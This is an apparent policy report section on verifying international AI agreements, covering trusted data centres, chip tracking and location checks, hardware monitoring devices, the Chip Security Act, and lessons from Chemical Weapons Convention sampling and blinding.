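### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running samples requires a building full of computers that neither side can secretly control. Harack and colleagues would put it in a country not closely aligned with either side, under the control of that country or an international body. Both sides would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. If there were several such centres in different countries, no host could gain influence by threatening to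 close its own.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement that needs no third country. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the host guarded the room around them, supervised the staff and limited what information could leave. This may suit a first agreement between two governments better, because the host's data would stay in a room it guards. The inspecting side would have to worry that the host, a rival with time and money, could compromise its equipment.

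Neither arrangement is ready. Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral centre could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of its security problems, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Rival countries' most valuable data would pass through one building, so a single break-in could expose all of it.

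Keeping the building small and using it only for verification would help. Harack and colleagues suggest that such a centre might have no outside network connection, although they have not settled how the two sides would then monitor it remotely. Governments could begin with a pilot that re-runs the training of a small public model. They could invite both countries' security services to try to steal a planted file, so that a successful theft would expose no real secrets.

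### Looking for undeclared sites

Everything so far applies only to sites the host has declared. MIRI's report recommends finding undeclared sites by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to house AI chips, and several smaller sites could train a model together. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips there and track them to declared data centres. According to the report, direct searches would probably be effective mainly for very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips.

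The chip accounts would have to be very accurate. The RAND paper cites an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those, almost 40,000 chips would be missing, enough for about eight sites of 5,000 chips each. MIRI's report warns that sites of roughly that size might together do a large training run. Chips sold before the agreement are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central record of them. The first declarations would therefore depend partly on sales documents and intelligence.

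Electricity records offer another check. A host may refuse to share data about its power grid because an enemy could use it to plan an attack, while the other side will not want to reveal what its satellites have seen. Harack and colleagues suggest that both could put their data into a secure computation that reports only whether the two sets conflict. Either side could still extract the other's secrets through a carefully chosen series of questions, so the agreement would have to limit how many each may ask.

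Most governments would find it easier to let inspectors track chips than search suspected sites, because no foreigner would have to enter a military base. Much of the burden would fall on the few places that make the chips, and the agreement would need their consent. If the chip records still did not match, the parties would need some right to visit a suspected site.

### Why many researchers want permanent monitoring

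The five-day delay that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows would do more harm at a data centre than at a chemical plant, where traces may survive cleaning. The host could stop a forbidden job within minutes, then delete the files and start a harmless job before the inspectors arrived. Shortening the notice to a few hours would not help much. An 84-hour inspection would also cover only about 1% of the year.

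All three groups therefore include some form of continuous monitoring. Besides the cameras and network devices, Harack and colleagues describe equipment that answers a coded signal every few seconds, so the other side would notice if someone disconnected or replaced it. A missed answer could prompt a question or a visit, but it would not prove cheating, because chips break down so often.

Permanent equipment is a heavier burden on the host than a visit, because it stays after the inspectors leave and may contain functions that the host has not found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that, without strong precautions, network devices and sensors could be used for spying or sabotage. A sensor with no hidden functions can still reveal too much. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a protected chip. Averaged readings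 do not pose the same risk.

Harack and colleagues describe a variant in which both sides lock a newly trained model with their own digital keys until the checks are complete. This would put strong pressure on the host to cooperate. But it would also let a rival withhold a model that the host had trained at great expense, and few governments are likely to accept that in a first agreement.

The American inspectors at Votkinsk are a precedent for permanent monitoring, but they checked what left the factory, whereas a network device would sit among the host's machines and read their traffic.

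A reasonable compromise is to record continuously but examine the records only at intervals. The devices would constantly send out commitments, which reveal nothing useful about the work, and the host would keep the data until the other side chose a sample. Hosts would prefer a long delay before the examination and inspectors a short one. With a three-month delay, a three-month training run could finish before anyone checked its first day. That might be acceptable if the agreement only required developers to test models some time after training, but not if it banned the run itself.

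The parties could limit permanent devices to the largest clusters and rely on visits and chip counts elsewhere. This would spare many smaller companies, but it would give a violator a reason to split its work among sites below the threshold.

### Comparing the three designs

| Design | Access the host must give | Readiness | Military sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Full hardware inspection at the start, permanent monitoring, samples of data for a neutral data centre | A few years of serious work | Separate siting, temporary exemptions, sealed data centres in secret locations |
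| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Depends on the layers: functions in chips, network devices, sensors, whistleblower schemes, interviews; intelligence work needs no consent | Methods based on people come first; the technical layers need more research | Confidentiality technology could also protect declarations of where chips are |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chip counts, cameras and exit controls, later also work records and re-running | Counts almost at once; most other methods need years | Chips that report only a rough location could reduce the need for visits |

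The MIRI design requires the least at first, and its first stage is the only one inspectors could carry out now with ordinary tools. But inspectors would learn only where the chips are, not what they are doing, so this stage would be enough for an agreement that limited the number of chips but not for one that limited training.

The RAND and Oxford groups disagree about how much verification should rely on people. The RAND paper treats whistleblower schemes and staff interviews as full layers of verification, partly because large AI projects involve so many employees. The RAND group found 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Harack and colleagues reply that a government can confine secret work to a few loyal people and threaten anyone who might talk. They expect whistleblower schemes to work in fairly open settings, but not in armed forces or secret state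 projects.

Harack and colleagues have the stronger argument about the cases that would worry a rival most. The RAND paper concedes that automation could reduce the number of people who know enough to report a violation. Interviews are still worth conducting at commercial sites, where they need no new technology.

Estimates of when the technical methods could be ready also differ. The Oxford report suggests that developers might need as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips. MIRI's report expects one such device to need up to two years of design and testing before it is fitted to existing chips. The RAND paper gives no date, but notes that the strongest network devices would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips, and that full coverage could require millions of devices. A government planning an agreement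 should allow at least two or three years, because a rival will want to test the devices by attacking them before it trusts them.

Harack and colleagues discuss military sites in the most detail, because they assume that armed forces will use AI and that an agreement may have to cover them. Their boldest proposal is a data centre inside a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container at a shared facility and seal it. The host would then move it to a secret location, where its devices would keep sending reports. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to return the container for inspection.

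The containers would let states verify what the chips do without revealing where they are, which no ordinary inspection can do. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. Signals from a container might give away its position, and it would have to return to the shared facility after every serious breakdown. For states that fear new models more than the use of existing ones, they suggest a simpler rule under which containers could only run finished models and all large-scale training would take place at known sites.

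The easier course is to exempt some military sites at first and tighten the rules later. An agreement that did this should limit the number of exempt chips as well as exempt sites. If a country with a million chips could exempt 5% of them, it would have 50,000 outside the inspections, enough for ten sites of 5,000 chips each. That might be tolerable in an agreement about testing commercial models, but under a ban on large training runs, the exemption could hide a banned run.

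## Checking chips and added devices

Devices that report on a data centre's chips are hard for both the inspecting government and the host to trust. The inspecting government has to rely on equipment in a building its rival controls, where staff could feed it false readings or replace it. The host has to install equipment that a rival may have designed and that might copy its data or shut down its chips. Features that reassure one side often alarm the other. For example, if a chip can refuse to run forbidden work, whoever controls that feature may also be able to stop permitted work.

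### The H20 dispute

The United States and China have already quarrelled over this without a treaty. In spring 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had designed computer chips as a scientist, told Reuters he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to track exported AI chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. That summer China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the American chip designer NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had made for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. PC Gamer reports that the regulator wanted to know whether the chips contained backdoors, or hidden ways in. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, it was also concerned about "tracking and positioning".

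The following week NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a denial in English and Chinese by its chief security officer, David Reber. Reber wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, and that they never should. He argued that hackers would find and exploit any such function. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the American government. Researchers soon found basic flaws in it.

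This is a good argument against remote shutdown. It is weaker against location reporting, and Reber approved of monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. But he offered no designs or test results that Chinese engineers could check. An AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, so even an honest company cannot settle the matter with a statement.

China also had reason to worry about future chips even if everything Reber wrote was true. An American legislator had publicly proposed chips that would not start without a licence, and Congress could later require such chips.

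### What Congress and NVIDIA have done since

The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsored, dates from May 2025 and is milder than his first proposal. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft did not require kill switches and banned features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

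The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026). The department could choose between methods such as on-site audits and location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text asks only for "periodic" audits, which would give operators time to move chips before the auditors came. The wording allows surprise visits but doesn't require the department to make them.

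In July, Senate leaders planned to add the act to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the act on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. On 4 December the act was close to passing but was not law, because Congress had still not released the final defence bill.

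The industry's position has shifted too. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Only Foster has given this account, and NVIDIA put nothing in writing.

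The account became more believable on 30 November, when NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for confirming where the chips are. American export-control officials can use the results in their audits. Bloomberg described this as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that the company gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to firms that declined.

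As NVIDIA described it in December 2025, Fleet Intelligence was optional and could not act as a kill switch, because it could read data from the chips but not change how they ran. But Reber defended monitoring on the grounds that the customer consents, and consent means less when a company has to accept monitoring to buy the chips. Chip tracking went from a congressman's proposal to a condition of sale in about a year and a half, so Chinese officials may reasonably wonder what other conditions will follow.

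### Where to put a check

The designers of an AI agreement have four main options, which differ in how much they reveal and whom the host has to trust.

| Option | What it proves | What it reveals | Who controls it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is within some distance of a known server | A rough location, plus anything else the software sends | Whoever runs the software and servers | In commercial use, but unproven against a hostile state |
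| Reporting built into the chip | What the chip ran, if its security holds | Anything from a yes or no to full details of the work | Usually the chip's designer | Limited versions exist |
| Added secure processor or sealed enclosure | Nobody has altered the server, and perhaps what it ran | Whether someone opened it, plus whatever the processor reports | Both sides, if they design it together | Seals exist; tamper-proof server cases do not |
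| Monitoring outside the chip | Traffic or power use fits the declared work, within a margin of error | Samples of traffic, or power readings | Both sides, if they design it together | Simple sensors exist; reliable analysis does not |

### Location checks

In a location check, a server sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time between sending the request and receiving the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Bends in the cable and slow equipment only make the chip seem farther away than it is. However, a determined host could use a microwave link, which carries signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would assume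 the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

Timing a chip's reply to a server gives an estimate of the chip's location. TechSpot quotes a former engineer, Tim Fist, as saying that this method gives the chip's country. Voltgrid News reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Either is precise enough for some export controls. Singapore is more than 2,000 km from mainland China, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. Inspectors under an AI agreement would usually need to know which building the chip is in, and Northern Virginia has dozens of data centres within a 20-mile circle. Twenty miles adds only about a third of a millisecond to a round trip, so a small network delay can spoil the measurement.

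A host that managed to copy a chip's key could have another machine, close to the server, answer in the chip's place. Even a genuine answer shows only where the chip is, not who is using it, and customers on another continent can rent the chip.

A host may find it easier to disclose a chip's rough location than to accept a visit, particularly at a military site. But the location software may send much more than the signed replies used to measure signal delay. The version that NVIDIA described in December 2025 streams data about each machine to a website hosted by NVIDIA, where customers can see how heavily they are using their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system judges location from both this kind of data and signal delay. A rival government would learn a good deal from a country's usage figures, so a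 treaty version should send only the signed replies, to servers that both sides have checked.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that NVIDIA ships each year. NVIDIA also uses cryptography to confirm that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but Voltgrid News reports that only its two newest generations support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence needs. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that prototypes already work on the older H100. The industry's word "untested" is therefore out of date for ordinary commercial use, but it still applies when a government has the money and skill to extract keys from its own chips, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

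### Reporting built into the chip

A chip could also keep a record of its own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* bases this option on secure boot, a common function that restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could log which program, data and model the chip used, then sign the record with a key that the host cannot read. Built-in reporting could be the most precise of the four options, because these details can only be inferred from outside the chip, using traffic or power use.

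Whoever approves a chip's system software controls its reports, and at present that is usually the chip's designer. China would have to trust an American company for reports from its NVIDIA chips, and the United States would have to trust reports from chips designed by a Chinese company such as Huawei. The parties could let the inspecting side approve the software instead, as the RAND paper suggests, but then a rival would decide what system software the host's chips could run. Few governments would accept that for chips their armed forces use.

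The security of current chips is also too weak. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. Years of effort can improve security. For example, publicly known methods of breaking into iPhones now work only on those with long-outdated software. But engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

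A host could also connect unaltered chips to altered ones that kept no records. To prevent this, the unaltered chips would have to check other chips' certificates and reject any chip without one. Built-in reports could help catch a careless company fairly soon, but they shouldn't be the only evidence against a government.

The most intrusive version would stop a chip from running unless it has a valid licence, as Foster first proposed. If each licence lasted 30 days and both governments had to sign every renewal, either government could shut down all of the other's chips within 30 days by refusing to sign, perhaps during a quarrel that had nothing to do with AI. If the host could renew its licences alone, the other government could no longer stop forbidden work.

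*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an intermediate arrangement in which a small group of the host's chips issues the licences. The inspecting side monitors those chips, so it sees every licence but cannot block one. A saboteur could still attack the licensing chips, so the host would need to keep spares in a secure place. Negotiators should prefer this arrangement to a shared lock because the inspecting side learns which chips are active without gaining power over them.

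### Secure processors and sealed enclosures

Engineers can also add security to servers that are already running. They could place a small secure processor beside the AI chips or enclose the whole server in a sealed case. Neither requires the host to replace its chips, and the parts can come from suppliers that both governments accept.

Seals can be tamper-evident or tamper-proof. A tamper-evident case shows that someone has opened it, so inspectors still have to examine a random sample of the cases. A tamper-proof case would have to resist every attempt to open it by a host with plenty of time and no witnesses. The RAND paper lists such cases among the things engineers have yet to design. An early version of a proposal called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees combined a tamper-proof case with equipment that would block forbidden work, which would again raise the question of who could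 shut down the server.

A seal on a server reveals almost none of the host's secrets, but it proves little by itself, because the host can run a forbidden program without opening the server. A secure processor that reads the server's traffic could check the program, but it might also read model weights. The host should insist that the processor report only agreed results, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

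Small processors are not automatically secure. One expert told the RAND researchers that security specialists had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. But both sides can study a simple device far more thoroughly than an AI chip. Some programs that isolate one customer's work from another's have only tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas the Linux operating system has millions. If someone finds a flaw that software can't fix, replacing a small processor also costs much less than replacing a $30,000 chip.

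### Monitoring outside the chip

Network taps copy samples of the data that passes between chips, and sensors measure properties such as power use and temperature. If a site draws more power than its declared work needs, or the work seems to take too long, the host may be running something else.

Network taps conflict with the host's security. Many companies want to encrypt the traffic between their chips so that a thief who reaches a cable cannot steal a model. A tap cannot check encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key. The host might agree to give the key to a jointly checked device on its premises, but giving it to a foreign government would defeat the purpose of encryption.

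Sensors reveal less, provided they average their readings over a long enough period. The parties can also choose how many to install. A site with 72,000 chips in 1,000 racks would need 72,000 sensors to measure each chip, or 1,000 to measure each rack. Measuring racks is cheaper and less intrusive, but leaves a larger margin of error in which to hide forbidden work.

The host can keep taps and sensors disconnected from the internet and let data out only in agreed amounts. A hidden function in a device could still collect secrets, but it would have trouble sending them out. The supplier also could not easily sabotage all the devices with a single command.

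### Letting the host take devices apart

The host will still want to know what is inside the devices before it installs them. The RAND paper recommends that both countries use the same simple, openly published designs, perhaps after developing them together. The host could scan every device it receives and dismantle a random sample. To check a chip, the host's engineers would remove one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. This process destroys the chip, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers.

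Suppose the inspecting side supplies 20 devices and the host may choose 10 to dismantle. If the inspecting side has altered one device, the host has a 50% chance of finding it. If it has altered two, the chance that the host misses both is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the host finds at least one about 76% of the time. The table assumes that the host always recognises an alteration in a device it dismantles.

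| Altered devices among 20 | Host dismantles 5 | Host dismantles 10 | Host dismantles 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 60% | 89% | 99% |
| 5 | 81% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The host should also decide where the remaining devices go, and it can assign them by lot. Suppose it dismantles 10 of the 20, and only one of the 10 places that need a device carries secret traffic. A single altered device then has a 5% chance (50% × 10%) of escaping dismantling and ending up in the secret place. The supplier has to provide twice as many devices as the host installs, which is reasonable for sensors but wasteful for AI chips.

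In a larger delivery, the chance of finding an altered device depends on what the supplier wants to do. Suppose the supplier delivers 10,000 devices and the host dismantles 100. To sabotage a large part of a country's computing, the supplier might have to alter 500 devices, and the host would almost certainly find one. To spy on one company, it might need to alter only one, which the host would have a 1% chance of finding. Dismantling therefore protects well against mass sabotage, but the host has to rely more on choosing where devices go and controlling what data leaves the building to protect against spying.

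Dismantling devices also cannot expose a function hidden in the agreed design, because every device would match the drawings. Both sides need time to study the design and to hire independent experts to attack it. They would also have to watch the devices being made, or at least be able to compare the finished devices with samples that both sides had kept.

Once the devices are installed in the host's building, the inspecting side has more reason to worry about tampering, so it should be able to remove a few at random and check them. A removed device may contain the host's data, so both sides should examine it together in the host country. They also need to agree beforehand which parts of its memory the host may erase, since erasing everything could destroy evidence of tampering.

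The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a modest precedent by letting a host examine the inspectors' equipment when it enters the country and exclude items that do not match the approved descriptions. Chemical inspectors take most of their instruments home after a few days, but a device added to an AI data centre might stay beside the host's chips for years, so the host has a good claim to examine it more thoroughly.

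### Imposed devices and shared ones

The same sensor or software could serve an export control or a treaty, but the host would have very different reasons to object in each case. Under the Chip Security Act, the United States would write the rules for exported chips and decide how to check them. Chips that stayed in the country would be exempt, so the complaint that the Act burdens states unequally is correct. American officials could reply that the purpose is to stop smuggling, which Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, acknowledged in the Senate on 3 December. That aim is legitimate, but it gives China no reason to cooperate.

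A reciprocal agreement could require both countries to install the same devices and let each dismantle the other's. This would answer much of the fear of hidden functions, and it would be harder to call the inspections a pretext when American companies had to accept them too. Other objections would remain:

- **Military secrets.** A device that works exactly as intended may still reveal how much computing a country has, or roughly where it is.
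- **Unequal dependence.** Chinese data centres contain American chips, while few American ones contain Chinese chips. Equal rules on built-in reporting would therefore ask China to trust its rival's companies more. Monitoring outside the chip would treat the two countries more evenly.
- **Legal rights.** A permanent device in a private building resembles a search that never ends.
- **Outside authority.** Joint design does nothing for a government that rejects foreign oversight on principle.

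Smuggled chips would cause a more practical problem, because a complete Chinese declaration would have to include chips that American law had forbidden anyone to sell to China. Their serial numbers could help American investigators find the smugglers, so Chinese companies would have a strong reason to hide these chips even if they used them only for permitted work. The first declarations would probably be incomplete unless the agreement prohibited the use of its records for export enforcement, but Congress might see that prohibition as an amnesty for smugglers.

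If Congress passes the Chip Security Act before any talks on verification succeed, Chinese officials may see every later device as an extension of American export controls. The United States could make a joint design more credible by installing the first devices in its own data centres and giving Chinese engineers spares to take apart.

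## Protecting business secrets when samples are analysed

A few drops from a chemical plant's pipes can show OPCW inspectors what the plant has been making. Their instrument can identify many of the compounds in a sample, including some that the company keeps secret. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore let a host restrict the instrument so that it reports only chemicals on the treaty's lists. This practice, known as blinding, addresses much of the industry's concern, but the test can miss a weapon made from an unlisted chemical.

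### What chemical companies feared losing

A trade secret in the chemical industry is often a small detail. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, explain that a slight process refinement can give a company a significant edge. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives examples such as a new catalyst, the order in which chemicals enter a reactor, and a customer list. Companies often choose not to patent such details, because a patent makes them public.

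An inspection could reveal these secrets through instrument panels, which show temperatures and pressures, and container labels, which can identify suppliers. A sample may also reveal information that inspectors did not ask for, because residue on a valve can contain traces of other products made with the same equipment.

Chemical companies were already targets of spying. In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the 11 chemical firms that replied reported attempts to steal their information. They described 21 incidents, six of which cost them a total of $86.25 million. Only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed replied, and those that had suffered losses were probably more likely to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that treaty inspections might add only slightly to the threat, since bribing an employee would usually be easier than planting a spy among the inspectors.

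A trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested whether an inspector could learn business secrets. The team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and whose task was to collect them. In two and a half days he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. This may have been a worst case, because he had no inspection duties and less supervision than the others. He got his information by looking at the plant and reading its records, so no restriction on laboratory instruments would have stopped him.

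### Why the industry supported inspections

The Chemical Manufacturers Association began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978, nine years before its board formally endorsed the treaty. Its members no longer made such weapons, and the outcry over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had shown them that military work could damage their reputation. They also preferred to help write the rules rather than leave that to diplomats.

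In June 1991 the association and foreign industry groups asked the negotiators to widen checks on civilian plants, with random inspections of all those capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have spread the burden beyond the plants making the listed dual-use chemicals, which were mainly in Western countries. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their secrets.

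The negotiators widened the inspections, though by less than the industry had proposed. The US government at first favoured the industry's proposal, then helped to narrow it to keep routine inspectors away from some sensitive military facilities. AI companies might likewise accept broader inspections than their governments want if their foreign competitors have to accept them too.

### The Confidentiality Annex

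France proposed a separate annex on confidential information in 1989. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes an unfinished draft that let either the state supplying the information or the OPCW's Director-General designate it as confidential. An accompanying proposal divided information into four classes, which were information open to the public, information open to member states, information open only to OPCW staff, and information that could never leave the plant. In one American trial, the host kept papers in the last class in a locked container on site, where inspectors could consult them on later visits.

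The table sets out the main protections in the final annex, with a weakness of each.

| Protection | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited requests | The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs | The host and the inspectors may disagree about the minimum |
| Classified handling | Staff see only what their work requires, where possible without the plant's name | Other states find it harder to judge the findings |
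| Facility agreements | The state and the OPCW settle in advance which areas, records and sampling points are open | They cost time and money, and many plants do not need one |
| Staff secrecy | Each employee signs an agreement that lasts until five years after leaving | A secret may keep its value for longer |
| Breach procedures | The Director-General can discipline staff and lift their legal immunity, and a commission settles disputes | The company still has to show who leaked the secret |

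The last weakness is the most serious for companies. A company's only evidence of a leak may be that a foreign plant started selling a similar product some months after the inspection. Even with better evidence, it could not sue the OPCW, which has legal immunity. The Office of Technology Assessment discussed a trust fund, paid for by all members, that would compensate companies for proven losses. Such a fund would give every government a financial reason to enforce the secrecy rules.

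Such protections can also weaken an inspection. The OPCW's legal adviser held that nobody could demand access to inspectors' notebooks, but in January 1998 the Executive Council let hosts copy them. Smithson expected inspectors to stop writing down their suspicions for fear that the host would bar them. She suggested recording facts about the plant on standard worksheets, which the host could copy, and keeping private notebooks for the inspectors' judgements. An AI agreement could easily adopt the same arrangement.

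### How inspectors analyse a sample

The treaty groups chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and ingredients with little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals are used commercially in small quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. At ordinary plants, inspectors take samples to check for undeclared chemicals from these lists.

The steps below follow both *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the US Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for American companies, and a fact sheet the OPCW laboratory produced around 2014.

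1. The inspectors ask for a sample and agree with the host which listed chemicals to look for.
2. Plant staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. If there is a facility agreement, they take it at a point named there.
3. The inspectors divide the sample into eight portions. They use two on site, give one to the host government, put one in joint custody and reserve four for outside laboratories.
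4. They adjust the instrument and run a test mixture of known chemicals. They also run clean solvent, to make sure that the equipment is not contaminated.
5. They extract the compounds from the sample and inject them into the instrument, a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The first part separates the compounds, and the second records a pattern of masses for each, which serves as its fingerprint.
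6. A computer compares each fingerprint with the OPCW's library. Under the 2006 procedure, a match score above 80% counted as an identification.
7. At the end of the day, the inspectors run the test mixture again.
8. If the result is unclear, the team leader can recommend sending portions to at least two outside laboratories.

The portable instrument can detect a listed chemical at 1 to 10 parts per million, or 1 to 10 grams in a tonne. It shows whether the chemical is present but not how much. Companies can offer their own equipment instead. The American authorities prefer to analyse a matching sample in private first, so they can prepare for any awkward result.

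### What blinding hides

In open mode, the chemist can see the fingerprint of every compound the instrument detects. In blinded mode, software called AMDIS displays only matches with the listed chemicals. Tucker's 2002 workshop described five levels of blinding, each withholding more than the one before. At the strictest level, the screen shows only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, not which one.

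The next table shows what the chemist would see in three imaginary samples, if the instrument works and the library is complete.

| The sample contains | Open mode | Blinded, naming listed chemicals | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret commercial product | The product's fingerprint | Nothing | No |
| The same product and sarin | Both fingerprints | Sarin | Yes |
| The same product and an unlisted nerve agent | Both fingerprints, though the library may not identify them | Nothing | No |

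In blinded mode, the innocent first sample and the third, which contains a weapon, give the same result. An open analysis might not identify the nerve agent either, but an experienced chemist could notice something suspicious in its fingerprint and ask for more tests.

Blinding also prevents the chemist from judging how good a match is. The software gives a score, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that analysts almost always need to look at the fingerprint behind a high score. At the strictest level of blinding, the chemist cannot tell whether a "yes" means a full or partial match.

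Workshop participants also complained that the chemist might not know whether the machine was working. The test mixture partly answers this complaint by showing that the instrument could detect known chemicals at the beginning and end of the day. It does not show that the instrument can find a weapons agent in a dirty industrial sample, where other compounds may interfere. Inspectors could check this by adding a trace of a known chemical to one portion of the sample and seeing whether the software reports it.

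Blinding can also harm an innocent company. The OPCW laboratory lists false positives among the biggest problems in sampling. To take invented figures, if inspectors analysed 50 samples a year and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A host might therefore want a fuller analysis that could clear its name. In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article from about 2007, Tucker argues that open (unblinded) mode would reduce such errors by allowing comparison with a larger library.

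Inspectors could not easily change the level of blinding once they had chosen it, so they needed a second instrument to move to a fuller analysis. This was difficult in practice because the portable instrument and its supporting equipment weighed about 1,500 kilograms, although lighter models were available by 2007.

The workshop proposed open analysis, with the host watching, as an alternative to blinding. The host could prevent anyone from copying the data, but a chemist might still remember a chemical fingerprint. American law provides another argument for blinding. The Supreme Court has allowed some warrantless searches that reveal only contraband, such as having a trained dog sniff a suitcase for drugs. Some lawyers thought that a sufficiently selective instrument might qualify for the same reason, an advantage that open analysis would give up. Negotiators could therefore start with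 blinded analysis and allow open analysis if the first result leaves a question.

The members could change the host's right to insist on blinding without amending the treaty, because that right comes from detailed rules they adopted at their first conference in 1997. A later conference could revise those rules.

### Weapons that are not on the lists

The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not on its lists, which only guide declarations and inspections. In 2007, most of the novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had invented in the 1970s and 1980s, were still unlisted. Tucker reports that Russia would not acknowledge having developed them, while several Western governments feared that listing them would help others make them. The OPCW's scientific advisers had warned in 2003 that ordinary inspections could not detect a violation involving unlisted chemicals.

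In 2019, members changed the treaty's lists of chemicals for the first time. They added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The additions included novichoks. The *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, counts 84 newly added Schedule 1 chemicals in the OPCW's 2024 reference book.

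The library has grown as well, from data on more than 1,000 listed chemicals at the time of the first review conference in 2003 to about 2,000 in 2007 and more than 5,000 by 2014. The OPCW laboratory was also working to obtain data on relevant unlisted chemicals. These changes have narrowed the gap for agents that governments already know about, but they do little to help identify a new one. The laboratory also acknowledges that the library may not include every listed chemical.

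A violator can evade blinded analysis by using an unlisted agent. Suppose blinded analysis finds a listed agent 90% of the time and never finds an unlisted one. If half of all violators use unlisted agents, inspectors detect 45% of violations. Improving the instrument until it finds 99% of listed agents would raise this only to about 50%. If inspectors also ran an open analysis that recognised 60% of unlisted agents, they would detect 75%. The figures for blinded analysis alone are optimistic, because a government that knows how blinding works has good reason to choose an unlisted agent every time.

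When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, however, its analysts may look for any chemical, listed or not.

### The American ban on exporting samples

Outside laboratories can identify compounds that a blinded instrument hides. The United States limits their use by forbidding samples from American facilities to be sent abroad for analysis. The Senate set this rule as condition 18 of its resolution approving the treaty on 24 April 1997, and Congress wrote it into law the following year.

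The best argument for the ban is that a company loses control of its secrets once a sample crosses the border. American courts can punish a chemist in Maryland who sells those secrets, but they may have no power over one abroad. The ban also leaves some room for independent checks. In 2006 the United States had two OPCW-approved laboratories, an Army centre at Edgewood in Maryland and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The treaty requires at least two laboratories for outside analysis, so the country would have had too few if either broke down or lost its approval.

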